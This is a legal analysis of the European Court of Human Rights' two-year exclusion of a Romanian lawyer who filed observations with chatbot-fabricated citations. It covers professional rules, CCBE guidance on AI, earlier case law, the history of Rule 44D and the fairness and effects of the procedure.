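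The national bar association (UNBR) set out lawyers' duties in more detail in a statute of December 2011. Article 7(2) of UNBR's *Statutul profesiei de avocat* (2011), in the version of June 2022, requires lawyers to act with conscientiousness, honour and professional probity towards clients and public institutions. Article 11 requires dignified, civil and loyal conduct towards the courts, and Article 12(2) makes professional training a duty as well as a right. None of these articles mentions citations or software. A later version, UNBR's *Statut din 2011 al profesiei de avocat*, dates from September 2024.

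Article 7(5) of the statute protects lawyers from discipline for what they say or write to a court, but only if they respect professional ethics. That protection makes sense for a lawyer who accuses an official of lying or argues an unpopular point. It seems unlikely to cover citing a judgment that does not exist, so it probably would not have protected the lawyer from discipline in Romania.

Romanian lawyers are also subject to a code of ethics, and the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), which represents the profession across Europe, has a charter of ten core principles. The Romanian text in the CCBE's *Codul Deontologic* includes professional competence and contributing to the good administration of justice. The charter's commentary adds that a lawyer must never knowingly give a court false or misleading information. A lawyer who believed the chatbot's citations were real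 has not broken that rule, but the Chamber's standard still covers her, since an honest lawyer can fail to act competently or prudently.

### The Court's case law on careless lawyers

The press release cites no earlier judgment, but two of its phrases match language in a line of cases about lawyers who wasted the Court's time. These are the "high level of professional prudence" and the Chamber's remark that the work the errors caused was incompatible with the Court's real functions under the Convention.

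Pridon Bekauri, the applicant in *Bekauri v. Georgia* (2012), was serving a life sentence for murdering a police officer and complained to the European Court about the sentence. His original lawyer missed two deadlines for observations and lost the case file twice. In March 2007 the Georgian Supreme Court granted her request to reduce the sentence to sixteen years, but nobody told the European Court, which declared the complaint about the life sentence admissible in June 2010. It learned of the reduction that October from the Government's observations and rejected the case as an abuse of the right to apply. It wrote that lawyers must spare it unmeritorious complaints and follow its procedure meticulously, and it warned against "wilful or negligent misuse" of its resources. The word "negligent" matters for AI cases because nobody has to prove an intention to deceive.

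The closest parallel to the Romanian case is *Stevančević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2017). A former army officer complained that he could not recover his flat in Sarajevo, but did not mention that he had received about €21,500 in compensation more than two years before applying. He told the Court he had not known about the payment. The Court found this highly improbable and noted that neither he nor his lawyer seemed to have checked the bank account. Such a check takes about as much effort as looking up a judgment on HUDOC. The Court repeated the formula from *Bekauri* and added that lawyers must "inquire diligently into all the details of the case".

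A committee used the same wording in *Bučuk and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2021), which suggests that the Court regards the duty as settled. In four applications, one lawyer complained on behalf of 51 people that the authorities had not enforced court judgments in their favour. The lawyer did not disclose that the authorities had since enforced some of them. The committee rejected all four applications, including the complaints of people whose judgments the authorities had still not enforced.

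In all three cases the lawyers failed to tell the Court about facts, and the respondent government supplied them. The Romanian case concerns statements about law. These are arguably less serious as deception, because the Court can look up its own judgments but not an applicant's bank account. But looking up fabricated citations still takes the Court's time, and wasted resources are also a central complaint in these decisions.

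### What professional bodies had told lawyers

In 2018, well before chatbots became popular, the CCBE published *The European Court of Human Rights*, a guide for lawyers with a foreword by the Court's then President. It told lawyers who relied on the Court's judgments in national courts to give full references with paragraph numbers and explain why each extract was relevant. It also said they should review the latest relevant judgments on HUDOC before advising a client on an application. Under the guide, a lawyer who took over a case after the national proceedings had to have real expertise in Convention law.

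In its *Guide on the use of generative AI by lawyers*, published on 2 October 2025, the CCBE warned that chatbots can produce "entirely fictional case law" and falsely attribute quotations to judges. It said lawyers who fail to verify the output may face consequences including professional sanctions and malpractice claims. The Romanian lawyer may have filed her observations before the guide came out.

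The guide is less strict about verification than the Chamber. Under the guide, lawyers should verify AI output before using it "where the use case requires". A footnote allows unverified output only for tasks that carry no risk, or where the recipient is fully informed about the lack of verification and its dangers. Read literally, the footnote would let a lawyer file unchecked citations with a prominent warning. The Chamber's wording has no such exception, and the warning would leave the Registry to check the citations. There may be no conflict over tasks that carry no risk, because the Chamber was concerned with case law and arguments, and using AI to correct spelling, for example, adds no new authority to check.

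The guide's confidentiality rules are more detailed. Lawyers should not enter any client data into a generative AI tool without appropriate safeguards, such as a contract that requires the provider to keep the data confidential or delete it immediately, or a system that runs on the firm's own computers. They should also read the provider's terms to find out whether it trains models on what users type. These rules also matter when checking citations, because a lawyer who pastes a whole set of observations into an online citation checker may disclose the applicant's medical history or asylum claim, when the checker needs only the references.

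The Romanian statute is even stricter about secrecy. Under Article 9, the duty is absolute and has no time limit. It also applies to the people the lawyer works with, and the lawyer must tell them so. Article 8 makes a breach a serious disciplinary offence.

Under the CCBE guide, a lawyer should be open with a client about using AI for a particular purpose if an informed client would probably object or attach conditions. The guide imposes no general duty to tell the court.

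The CCBE presents all this as an overview of current issues, not as binding rules. Its later *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) says lawyers need to know enough about the technology to recognise when they should not use a tool and when they need a specialist's help. The Polish bar council, the Naczelna Rada Adwokacka, has gone further in one respect. It has proposed adding to its code of ethics that an advocate who uses technological tools remains personally responsible for the form and content of the work.

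The legal profession's publications in Romania had also taken up the subject. Lupu's *Considerații relative la recentul Ghid privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* (2022) introduced readers of UNBR's website to an earlier CCBE guide to AI tools, several months before ChatGPT appeared. In UNBR's *Teze prealabile lege avocatura* (2025), a working group included AI among the topics for a planned new law on the profession. That December, UNBR's *Newsletter nr 24* (2025) reported on European training projects that covered the ethical and responsible use of AI in legal practice. The Bucharest bar's website carries the CCBE's 2025 guide in French, but the lawyer probably belonged to the Iași bar, since the Court asked that bar to comment.

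This material gave Romanian lawyers ample warning in general terms. It probably made little difference whether this lawyer had read any of it, because the Chamber derived the duty to check from older rules on competence, which applied to her with or without guidance on AI.

### The admission

The Chamber called the lawyer's admission of insufficient checking an understatement because she had not checked certain references at all. "Not sufficiently" implies that she had looked at each reference but missed something, for example by misreading a paragraph in a long judgment.

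Courts often give credit for a prompt and full admission, since it saves time and suggests that the lawyer won't repeat the mistake. Her admission did little of either. By the time the Court considered excluding her, the Chamber had found the errors itself, and it still had to work out how much she had checked. She could have helped more by going through the observations reference by reference, marking what she had verified and withdrawing the rest. She also called the errors "inaccuracies", which made it harder to believe that she understood what had gone wrong.

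It is unclear whether the understatement lengthened her exclusion. The European Court of Human Rights reports the Chamber's view of the admission but not how much weight it had, and she may have received some credit for acknowledging the AI use. The safest conclusion is that a partial admission did not prevent her exclusion.

Other lawyers have been much less candid. The Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* describes an Ontario lawyer who filed a document citing three non-existent cases. She first denied using ChatGPT, then told the judge that her staff had used generative AI for research, and later blamed a law student. During an investigation she admitted that she had prepared the document herself and had employed no student at the time. The Romanian lawyer's account of how much she had checked fell short, but nothing published about her case suggests that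 she invented explanations like these.

Professional secrecy can make it harder for a lawyer to explain fully what happened. A record of the lawyer's exchanges with the chatbot might show what she asked for and what she verified, but it might also contain confidential facts about the applicants. Article 8(3) of the Romanian statute lets lawyers reveal secrets to defend themselves in criminal or disciplinary proceedings, but only as far as strictly necessary. It is debatable whether an exclusion under Rule 44D counts as disciplinary under that article. Secrecy would not have stopped her from admitting that she had not opened certain judgments.

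### Does checking everything cancel the time saved?

Reading every cited passage is slow, so one could object that it leaves no reason to use AI. The CCBE's 2025 guide lists faster research and drafting among AI's potential benefits but does not estimate how much time lawyers save once verification is counted.

Whether AI is worthwhile depends on how much drafting time it saves and how many of its citations fail the check. To take invented figures, if the observations cite 20 cases and each takes ten minutes to read, checking them takes 200 minutes. A careful lawyer who drafts without AI has to read those passages too, so the only extra work is replacing the citations that fail. Assume that finding another case and rewriting the argument takes an hour. If 5% of the citations fail, the lawyer has one to replace, and AI is worthwhile if it saves more than an hour of drafting. If 40% fail, the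 lawyer has eight to replace, and AI has to save more than a full working day.

Lawyers who must check AI-generated text therefore gain nothing from an unreliable tool but keep much of the benefit of a good one. The duty adds the most work for a specialist who knows the leading cases and would otherwise have cited them from memory. She can limit this work by choosing the cases herself and using AI only to organise or translate her text, although she would still have to check any argument the tool added.

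Skipping the check also leaves the work to someone else, which in the Romanian case was the Court. A lawyer can delete a false reference from a draft in seconds.

### Lawyers with few resources

A large firm can give the checking to a junior lawyer and pay for a secure AI system. A sole practitioner with a human rights case can do neither, and often has a client who can't pay for extra hours. The law firm Hogan Lovells argues that the English Bar Council's November 2025 guidance, by stressing verification, confidentiality and cyber security, steers barristers towards private AI systems, which large commercial practices can fund more easily than publicly funded practitioners can.

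The objection is stronger for confidentiality than for verification. Secure systems cost money, but HUDOC is free, and the Chamber required only a check against a source of that kind. A poorly funded lawyer still lacks time for the check. Bars can save such lawyers a little time by helping them get research tools, though they still have to read the judgments. The Barreau de Paris (2025), for example, arranged free access to an AI legal research tool for members practising alone or in pairs until the end of 2025, with a reduced price for 2026.

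A lower standard for small practices would also put the risk of false citations on their clients. Applicants with little money usually can't hire a second lawyer to review the first one's work, and a false citation weakens their case as much as anyone else's. The Court has not disclosed whether the Romanian lawyer worked alone or what the applicants paid her, so it is unclear whether a lack of resources played a part.

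### When two lawyers act together

The President excluded only one of the applicants' two representatives. The press release says "she had submitted" the observations, which suggests that the Chamber held the person who filed them responsible. The Court has not explained why the other representative was not excluded. That lawyer may have had no part in the drafting, or may not have known that AI was used.

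*Bekauri* suggests that a co-representative cannot always rely on this. Two more lawyers joined that case in July 2006, and the Court assessed their conduct separately. It called the original lawyer's conduct "deplorable", and also found it unacceptable that the other two, having taken responsibility for the case, did not learn of the reduced sentence for more than three years. By analogy, a representative who puts their name to observations would have to make sure someone had checked the citations, even if a colleague wrote the whole text.

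In a US immigration case, an appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each over fabricated cases and suspended both from practising before it for six months, according to sud.ua's *In the USA, the court harshly punished lawyers for fabricated cases*, which relies on Reuters. The lawyers had blamed typing errors and denied that AI was the cause.

The CCBE's 2018 guide warned that coordination can be a problem when a client instructs several lawyers. The sensible arrangement is for the lawyers to agree who will check each reference and for that person to record the check. Under *Bekauri*, though, this agreement might not protect a co-representative who never read the observations.

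## How the Court's power to exclude lawyers developed

In *Bekauri* the Court rejected the client's application because of his lawyers' conduct. The rules at the time also let a judge act against a lawyer directly, but their wording covered only the current case. In December 2018 the Court nevertheless used one of those rules to bar a Ukrainian lawyer permanently from every case. It rewrote the rules a little over three years later, introducing the present Rule 44D.

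### Two powers over a single case

The August 2021 edition of the European Court of Human Rights' Rules of Court still has the old text of Rules 36 and 44D. According to its footnotes, the judges had last amended Rule 36 in July 2003 and had not changed Rule 44D since inserting it on 13 December 2004. The same wording therefore applied in 2018.

In exceptional circumstances, former Rule 36 § 4 (b) let the president of a Chamber bar a representative at any stage from representing or assisting the applicant, who then had to look for someone else. The president could base this decision on the representative's conduct or on "the circumstances", which presumably covered problems that were nobody's fault, such as serious illness.

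Former Rule 44D covered representatives' written and oral submissions. If these were "abusive, frivolous, vexatious, misleading or prolix", the president of the Chamber could exclude the representative from the proceedings, refuse all or part of the submissions, or make any other order that seemed appropriate. The rule did not require exceptional circumstances, so its wording allowed a president to exclude a lawyer just for submissions that were too long. Unlike Rule 36, which concerns only applicants, it applied to both sides, because "party" in the rules includes the government.

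The judges inserted Rule 44D as one of five new rules on the conduct of parties. Rule 44A requires parties to cooperate with the Court. Rule 44B lets a Chamber's president take appropriate steps when a party disobeys an order, and Rule 44C lets the Court draw its own conclusions when a party withholds evidence. Under Rule 44E, a Chamber can drop an application that the applicant has stopped pursuing. Neither former Rule 44D nor former Rule 36 § 4 (b) required the president to hear the lawyer before excluding them or to give reasons.

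### The permanent ban of December 2018

On 12 December 2018 the Court announced that it had permanently banned Nataliya Yevgenivna Tselovalnichenko from representing or otherwise assisting applicants in pending or future cases. It cited Rule 36 § 4 (b). A case-law website reproduced the announcement under the title *Unprecedented lifelong exclusion of a Ukrainian lawyer*.

The Court gave two grounds for the ban. She had submitted documents with "obvious signs of forgery" in a number of applications, and in several others she had applied on behalf of dead people without telling the Court that they were dead. The Court did not disclose how many applications this concerned, what the documents were or what made the forgery obvious. The two grounds may overlap, because an applicant with a lawyer has to sign the part of the application form that authorises the lawyer to act. If the applicant was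 dead, someone else may have signed.

Press reports summarised in Leyla-Denisa Obreja's *ECtHR Orders Permanent Ban* (2019) describe Tselovalnichenko as a human rights activist who chaired the Luhansk Human Rights Initiative. Specialists reportedly knew her for trying to "flood" the Court with applications about the fighting in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine.

The ban left her clients without their representative, so the Court could not notify them through her as it normally would. Under Rule 37, a message to a party's advocate counts as a message to the party. The Court instead decided to write to all her clients with pending cases at their last known home addresses. Post did not reach some of those areas, presumably because of the war, so the Court asked the media to publicise the ban, hoping also to warn anyone who was thinking of applying. This may be why it published her name, which it did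 not do with the Romanian lawyer.

If the Court had not yet notified the government of a case, her client could appoint a new representative at any time or wait until one was needed. If it had, the Court regarded representation as compulsory and asked the client to appoint someone else. The Court set no deadline for this in its announcement. It also asked the Ukrainian Government to send the decision and the reasons for it to the national bar association.

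### Obreja's objections and the old text

Obreja, a human rights scholar and lawyer, published her critique in the *Harvard International Law Journal* in February 2019. She argued mainly that the Court had used a power that covered only a single case to ban a lawyer from all cases before it. Rule 36 § 4 (b) referred to "the applicant" in the singular and gave the power to the president of a single Chamber. She concluded that the ban was probably *ultra vires* (beyond the Court's powers).

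The old text supports her. Under the rule, the applicant was to find another representative, which makes no sense for people who have not applied yet. At most, presidents could have removed Tselovalnichenko from her pending cases one by one. The rule is harder to apply to future cases, because qualified advocates, unlike other representatives, did not need a president's approval to act. If Tselovalnichenko belonged to the Ukrainian bar, as the message to the bar association implies, the Court could not have excluded her by withholding approval.

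Obreja also considered whether other rules could justify the ban. Former Rule 44D let a president make any appropriate order in response to misleading submissions, and forged documents would surely qualify. She accepted that a broad reading might support a ban, but not one that outlasted the proceedings. That seems right, because the most severe measure the rule named was exclusion "from the proceedings", and it would be odd if the catch-all words that followed allowed exclusion from every case. Rule 44B is a weaker basis because it applied when a party disobeyed an order, and the Court mentioned no such order.

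She was right that no rule mentioned a permanent ban, but this adds little to her argument about scope. An order removing a lawyer from one case lasts as long as the case does, so the drafters had no reason to specify a length.

The announcement attributed the decision to "the Court" without identifying the judge or Chamber responsible, an omission Obreja also criticised. The rules define "the Court" to include the plenary Court, a Chamber and several other formations, but do not mention a Chamber's president, the only person with power under Rule 36 § 4 (b). The Registry probably used the term loosely. If it did not, the decision came from a body that had no such power under the rule.

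Obreja relied on recommendations that the Council of Europe adopted in 2000, which say that lawyers facing discipline should be able to take part in the proceedings and ask a court to review the outcome. She wrote that it was unclear whether Tselovalnichenko had been able to defend herself, and that the Court had apparently not respected these safeguards. The announcement does not mention whether Tselovalnichenko could defend herself, so it supports only the first statement. The old rules neither required the Court to invite comments nor prevented it from doing so. The recommendations are also for member states, not the Court, although it is awkward for a human rights court to offer lawyers less than it would expect of a national bar.

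Obreja's objection about appeals is stronger. The old rules allowed no appeal, and a lawyer cannot bring a Convention complaint against the Court because it is not a state. She was particularly concerned about reputation, since the Court had publicly accused a named person of fraud and she knew of no criminal proceedings. But with so few facts available, she thought it might be premature to claim a violation.

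The Court's announcement gave two grounds in a single sentence, with no figures or evidence, which is too little for an outsider to judge whether the circumstances were exceptional. Obreja slightly overstated this when she wrote that the Court had published nothing about its reasoning. As she noted, the rules did not define "exceptional". They also did not require a president to publish reasons or even to write them down.

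Other parts of the critique are less convincing. Obreja asked how a court that cannot conduct criminal investigations could decide that documents were forged. But she accepted that the old rule did not require a criminal conviction. The president only had to consider that the lawyer's conduct warranted removal. Proof of forgery was also not needed for the concern about applications made on behalf of dead people. She suggested that the Court could have rejected the suspect evidence and let the lawyer continue, but this would not have addressed those applications.

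She also questioned whether an international court should discipline lawyers at all, when national bars give them the right to practise. The ban did not take away Tselovalnichenko's right to practise in Ukraine, but it made an exception to the position under Rule 36, where a national qualification is ordinarily enough to act in Strasbourg. A court needs a clear rule to make such an exception.

### The rewrite of February 2022

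The judges amended Rule 36 and Rule 44D together on 7 February 2022. The European Court of Human Rights' September 2025 edition of the rules gives the date in footnotes but no reasons, and the Court does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The new text addresses several of Obreja's objections, and she had urged the Court to codify the procedure and safeguards for bans. There is no evidence that her article prompted the change. The Court had imposed the 2018 ban itself and could have noticed on its own that the rule it cited did not mention bans. It could also change the rules itself, since it is "master of its own Rules", subject to a degree of consultation, as the CCBE (2026) wrote in comments on a later proposal.

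The judges first moved the passage on abusive and misleading submissions from Rule 44D to Rule 36 § 4 (b) and dropped its mention of excluding the representative. Removal from a case now has its own provision, Rule 36 § 4 (c), which always requires exceptional circumstances and a chance for the representative to comment. Lawyers are therefore better protected against removal from a single case than they were before 2022.

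This left Rule 44D free for exclusion from all cases. The wording in the September 2025 edition was almost certainly still in force on 13 November 2026. It matches the procedure described in the Court's press release, and the amendments the Court consulted the CCBE about in early 2026 concerned only Rules 36 and 44.

Under paragraph 1, the President of the Court may, in exceptional circumstances, bar an advocate or other approved representative from representing or assisting a party before the Court if the President considers that the person's conduct warrants it. The exclusion may last for "a definite or indefinite period". It must be based on conduct, whereas a Chamber's president can remove a representative from a single case because of the circumstances alone. The paragraph might also cover a private advocate who assists a government, since governments are parties too and their official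 representatives, called Agents, may have advocates assist them.

Under paragraph 2, the President can act only after a Chamber has made a reasoned proposal. The lawyer and any government or bar association concerned must have the chance to comment. The President must give reasons for the decision and inform all of them of it. The wording does not make clear whether the comments should come before the Chamber makes its proposal or only before the President decides. The paragraph sets no minimum time for comments and does not provide for an oral hearing.

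The government's role is debatable because it is often the lawyer's opponent in the litigation, yet it can comment on whether the lawyer should be allowed to continue. Obreja had asked for rules to stop states from putting pressure on lawyers when the states' own interests are at stake. In March 2026 the CCBE raised a similar concern about a proposal to let the Court ask a respondent government to arrange an independent representative for a child or other vulnerable applicant. It warned that the state might pick "compliant" people and wanted bar associations to have priority. Rule 44D offers some protection because the bar can also comment and only a Chamber can propose an exclusion.

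Paragraph 3 lets an excluded person ask the President, giving reasons, to restore the right to represent parties. The President may agree after consulting any government and bar association concerned and, where appropriate, the Chamber that proposed the exclusion. The paragraph sets no waiting period, so a lawyer could apply at once. The request is not an appeal, because it goes back to the office that ordered the exclusion and no other judge reviews the original decision. The procedure suits a lawyer who has corrected the problem better than one who argues that the Court got the facts wrong.

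Read literally, paragraph 3 does not help Tselovalnichenko either, because it applies to a person excluded "under paragraph 1", but the Court barred her under the old Rule 36. The President might still consider a request from her, but the text does not entitle her to make one.

The table compares Obreja's objections with the amended rule.

| Objection to the 2018 ban | Rule 44D since February 2022 | Answered? |
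|---|---|---|
| The power covered only one case | The exclusion applies to any party before the Court (§ 1) | Yes |
| No rule mentioned a permanent ban | The period may be definite or indefinite (§ 1) | Yes |
| Nobody knew which judge or Chamber had decided | The President decides on a Chamber's proposal (§§ 1 and 2) | Yes, though the Court need not name the Chamber |
| The lawyer had no right to respond | The lawyer must have the chance to comment (§ 2) | Mostly, but there is no right to an oral hearing |
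| There was no appeal | The lawyer can ask the President to restore her rights (§ 3) | Only in part |
| The Court did not publish its reasons | The President must give reasons (§ 2) | Only in part, as the Court need not publish them |
| "Exceptional circumstances" had no definition | The term remains undefined | No |

The amendment removes the doubt about whether the rules allow such a ban. Its weaker points are publication and review, and each weakness makes the other worse. Published reasons would let lawyers and scholars examine an exclusion if no second judge does, and independent review would matter more if the reasons stay private. The old rules offered neither, so a lawyer facing exclusion is still much better off on paper than Tselovalnichenko was.

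### Exclusions since 2018

The Court mentioned the new power without using it in *Ferrara and Others v. Italy*, decided in May 2023, and again in March 2026. Both times, it reserved the right to exclude representatives whose conduct was "systematic or otherwise aggravated".

In the Court's later case, *Dmytro Mykolayovych Volozhanin against Ukraine and Ruslan Mykhaylovych Znakovan against Ukraine* (2026), two men complained about conditions in Ukrainian detention. Volozhanin claimed to have spent eleven months in a Kyiv detention centre, but the centre's records showed three. Znakovan complained that he was still being held in a prison he had left almost a month earlier. The Ukrainian Government supplied the correct dates, and neither man explained the difference.

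Both applicants had experienced lawyers. One had represented hundreds of applicants before the Court and the other dozens, mainly in cases about detention conditions. The Chamber considered that the lawyers must have known how the length of detention affects compensation. It noted that more than 300 similar applications had arrived since the start of 2025, and that with so many it had to rely on representatives to show "a high level of prudence". It rejected both applications as an abuse of the right to apply.

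In that decision, the Chamber did not propose to exclude either lawyer. It left their clients to claim malpractice damages in the national courts, where appropriate. The consequences therefore fell on the applicants, as in *Bekauri*, even though the Court had gained a clear power to exclude lawyers four years earlier.

The Romanian lawyer was not the first whom the Court barred from all cases, since Tselovalnichenko came before her. She may be the first excluded under the amended Rule 44D, or the first excluded over AI, but the Court did not claim either in its press release. The rule does not require the Court to publish exclusions, so it could have excluded other lawyers since 2022 without announcing it.

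## The exclusion procedure in the Romanian case and its effects

The press release about the Romanian lawyer appears to be the only public account of the amended Rule 44D being applied. The rule's wording does not make clear when the lawyer may comment or whether she sees what others write about her, but the Romanian case at least partly clarifies both points.

### From the errors to the decision

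The exclusion proceedings arose from an ordinary case. After the Chamber found the errors, the Court spent considerable time checking the observations and then opened separate proceedings under Rule 44D of the Court's rules. Under Rule 38A, a Chamber considers procedural questions alongside the case unless its president decides otherwise. If that rule covers a proposal to exclude a lawyer, the separate proceedings did not have to delay the applicants' complaint. It is unclear whether they did.

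The Court asked the lawyer, the Romanian Government, the national bar and the Iași bar to comment on the proposed exclusion. The Iași bar did not reply, but the other three evidently did, because the Chamber took their comments into account. The Court has not disclosed what they wrote, so the Government and the national bar may have supported the exclusion, opposed it or asked for a shorter one.

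The Court then circulated the comments and invited replies, although Rule 44D requires only a chance to comment. According to the press release, the comments went to "the parties", which the rules define as the applicant and the state. Here the term probably means everyone who had commented, since it would make little sense to leave the lawyer out of the replies. If the Registry used the term as the rules define it, the applicants saw the comments too.

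The Chamber next sent the President a reasoned proposal to exclude the lawyer for two years. He approved it on 13 November 2026 without changing the length. The Court notified her of the decision and its reasons, and informed the Government and both bars. It also informed the applicants, although Rule 44D does not require this.

### Is the procedure fair?

The judges whose time the lawyer had wasted also established what she had done wrong, assessed her explanation and proposed the penalty. The Court ruled against a more extreme version of this arrangement in *Kyprianou v. Cyprus* (2005). Cypriot judges had convicted a defence lawyer of contempt for what he said to them during a trial and sentenced him to five days in prison. The Grand Chamber found a breach of the right to an impartial tribunal because the judges he had offended also tried and sentenced him.

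The Convention does not bind the Court itself, but the same reasoning supports giving the final decision to someone outside the Chamber, as Rule 44D does. How much this protects a lawyer depends on how closely the President looks at the file the Chamber has prepared. His approval of exactly two years is consistent with either a careful review or a formality.

Some of the findings are less open to bias than others. Anyone can look up whether a judgment exists, so an irritated judge and a neutral one should get the same answer. They could easily disagree about whether the lawyer's admission was an understatement or how serious the errors were as a whole.

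The timing of her comments may also have put the lawyer at a disadvantage. She commented before the Chamber finalised its proposal, and nothing in the press release suggests that she could respond to the final version before the President acted on it. If she could not, she may have had no chance to contest the finding that she had not checked certain references at all. The Court could easily fix this by sending the lawyer the final proposal and giving her a short time to reply.

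The Chamber's account of the harm is partly circular. The harm it counted against the lawyer included the time the Court spent opening the Rule 44D proceedings and corresponding with the others involved. Every lawyer who faces exclusion causes this work, and one who contests it causes more. The time spent checking the observations is a better measure of harm, because her errors made that work necessary whether or not the Chamber sought to exclude her.

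The Romanian Government was presumably the respondent, as the press release mentions no other government, so it was commenting on its opponents' lawyer. The round of replies reduces this problem if she saw the Government's comments. Her clients were in a weaker position because Rule 44D gives applicants no chance to comment, although they may know best how losing her would harm them.

Without an appeal, the lawyer can answer the President's reasons only in a request to restore her rights. This seems adequate for a two-year exclusion that rests largely on errors anyone can check. It would be much less adequate for an indefinite exclusion based on disputed facts, such as who forged a document, because nobody outside the original process would ever test the evidence.

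### Restoration

The Court expressly left open the possibility of restoring the lawyer's rights under Rule 44D § 3. A fixed-term order presumably lapses by itself, so restoration could only shorten her exclusion. If the two years run from the date of the decision, they end in mid-November 2028. Someone excluded indefinitely can regain these rights only through a successful request.

Paragraph 3 requires a reasoned request but sets no other criteria. The Chamber has already rejected the lawyer's account of her own checking, so a promise to be more careful would probably not be enough. She would have a stronger case if she could show, for example, a record of recent work in which she had checked every reference against HUDOC.

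A request could also take a long time to decide, because the President has to consult others first. If the consultation again involves comments and replies, the exclusion might end before a request made late in the second year is decided. Guyomar's three-year term as President runs until late May 2028, so a request in the last six months of the exclusion could go to a successor, who would not be reviewing their own decision. There appears to be no public example of a restoration, so it is hard to predict what would persuade a President or how long the decision would take.

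### What the exclusion covers

The exclusion applies to pending and future cases. The English press release and the European Court of Human Rights' French text differ slightly on whom the lawyer may not help. The English refers to "litigants", the French to *requérants* (applicants), and Rule 44D to "a party". Under any of these wordings, she cannot act for an applicant.

The ban on "otherwise assisting" them bars her from staying on as an adviser while a colleague signs the documents. It would be hard to enforce against work the Court never sees, such as a draft she writes for another lawyer. That lawyer would still be responsible for what they filed.

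The ban may not cover all activities before the Court. The rules distinguish parties from third parties, which are people or organisations that the Court allows to comment on someone else's case. Read literally, Rule 44D would let an excluded lawyer write such comments for a human rights organisation, though a President might well object. The rule also does not seem to stop her from lodging her own complaint, since she would be an applicant and not a representative. The press release does not mention either situation.

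### The applicants in this case

The applicants still have their other representative, so they do not need to find a new one. The Court can keep writing to them through that lawyer, who now has to do the work of both and may have to learn parts of the case that the excluded lawyer handled.

A more pressing problem is what happens to the observations, because the Court has not disclosed whether the Chamber accepted them, ignored the false parts or refused them, as Rule 36 § 4 (b) would have allowed. If the applicants want to replace them, Rule 38 § 1 may prevent this, because it keeps late observations out of the case file unless the president of the Chamber decides otherwise. The remaining representative would therefore probably have to ask permission to file a corrected version. A good argument for granting it is that the applicants did not write the false citations, and the judges would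 otherwise have to decide the case with unreliable arguments from one side.

The press release does not suggest that the Chamber rejected the application as an abuse, as the Court did in *Bekauri*. The judges have to apply the Court's real case law whatever the lawyers cite, so the applicants could still win. Even then, they might not recover what they paid for the faulty observations, because the Court reimburses only legal costs that were necessary and reasonable. They would then have to seek the money from the lawyer, in Romania if necessary.

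### Her other clients

The Court has not disclosed whether the lawyer has other cases before it. If she does, the effects on those clients depend, under the general rules, on the stage each case has reached.

As in 2018, a client would need to replace her straight away only if the Court has already sent the case to the government. Under Rule 45 § 3, the new lawyer must supply a written authority to act. If observations are due soon, the client should also ask for more time, because the exclusion does not automatically extend deadlines.

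The most serious risk is that a client never learns of the exclusion. The Court now has to contact these clients directly, and they may have moved since they gave their addresses on the application form. A Chamber might then take a client's silence for a loss of interest and strike out the case under Rule 44E. Rule 43 § 5 lets the Court restore a case to its list, but only in exceptional circumstances. A client who did not know that their lawyer could no longer act would have a strong argument for restoration.

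These clients may also be free to return to her later. Strasbourg cases can take years, so a case now at an early stage may still be pending when the exclusion ends.

### Her right to practise in Romania

The exclusion does not automatically end the lawyer's right to practise in Romania, as Hodea (2026) pointed out in *O avocată din România, interzisă doi ani la CEDO din cauza AI-ului* the day after the announcement. She can still represent people in Romanian courts, rely on Strasbourg judgments there, and handle the national stage of a case that another lawyer later takes to the Court.

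Article 14 of Law no. 51/1995 lists grounds that make a person unworthy of being a lawyer. The extract in Hamangiu includes a prison sentence for an intentional crime that damages the profession's reputation, abuses of fundamental rights that a court has established, and serious disciplinary offences for which the profession has already expelled the person. An order barring a lawyer only from the Strasbourg court does not match any of these grounds. The lawyer could lose her right to practise over the observations only if the Romanian profession brought its own case and imposed its own penalty.

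Such a case would normally start at the lawyer's local bar, where the council investigates complaints and a disciplinary commission decides them. The national bar has a central disciplinary commission. The possible penalties are a reprimand, a warning, a fine, a temporary ban on practising and expulsion from the profession.

A disciplinary commission could use the Chamber's finding that the lawyer's conduct fell short of duties that also exist in Romanian law. The finding does not decide a Romanian disciplinary case, but a commission would need a good reason to disagree with it. It is less clear whether the bars have the President's full reasons. According to the press release, the Court gave the reasons to the lawyer, and the bars "have also been informed", which could mean that they received only the outcome. Unlike the public, the bars presumably know which case it was and could ask to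 see the observations in the Court's file.

The Iași bar may have had an innocent reason for not responding. If the lawyer is a member, the bar would be the first to handle a disciplinary complaint against her, and commenting in Strasbourg could have made it appear to have prejudged the matter. Or it may have missed the letter or the deadline. Either way, the Chamber did not hear from the body probably best placed to describe her professional record.

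It is not clear whether either bar has opened disciplinary proceedings since 18 November. Hodea quotes no reaction from them, but her article appeared only a day after the announcement. A formal position from the national bar could take much longer because its council, made up of the heads and elected representatives of the local bars, meets once a quarter, according to the text of the law in Hamangiu (2020). Capital's *UNBR propune actualizarea Legii profesiei de avocat* reports that the national bar has announced a draft amending Law no. 51/1995, but there is no sign of a link with this case.

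### Why the Court did not name her

The Court has not explained why it named the Ukrainian lawyer in 2018 but not the Romanian one. A likely reason is that the earlier case was more serious. The 2018 ban was permanent and involved an accusation of forgery. The Romanian lawyer's exclusion lasts two years, and the press release does not accuse her of intending to deceive anyone. If the Court had named her, searches for her name would keep bringing up the case long after her exclusion ended.

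The Court also has less need of publicity this time, because letters should reach most clients in Romania.

Anonymity protects her, but it also means that people planning a complaint to Strasbourg can't tell from the press release whether the lawyer they have in mind is the one the Court excluded. They would have to ask a bar association or rely on her to tell them. If a new client hired her and she filed the application anyway, the Court would presumably tell the client to find someone else, but by then the time limit for applying might have passed. The Court could prevent this without another press release by telling prospective clients who ask whether a particular lawyer may act.

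The protection is also incomplete. The press releases reveal her nationality, her gender and the bar she probably belongs to, which narrows the possibilities to a fairly small group of lawyers who take cases to Strasbourg. On the evening of the announcement, one Romanian news site published a name, attributed to another outlet. The Court has not confirmed the name. If it is wrong, the person named has no published decision she can use to clear herself.

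## The "exceptional circumstances" test and the milder measures available

Under Rule 44D, the President of the European Court of Human Rights may exclude a lawyer only "in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the rule does not define. Rule 39, on urgent temporary measures, gives more guidance by tying the same phrase to an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. Rule 44D adds only that the lawyer's conduct must, in the President's view, warrant exclusion, without specifying what kind of conduct does.

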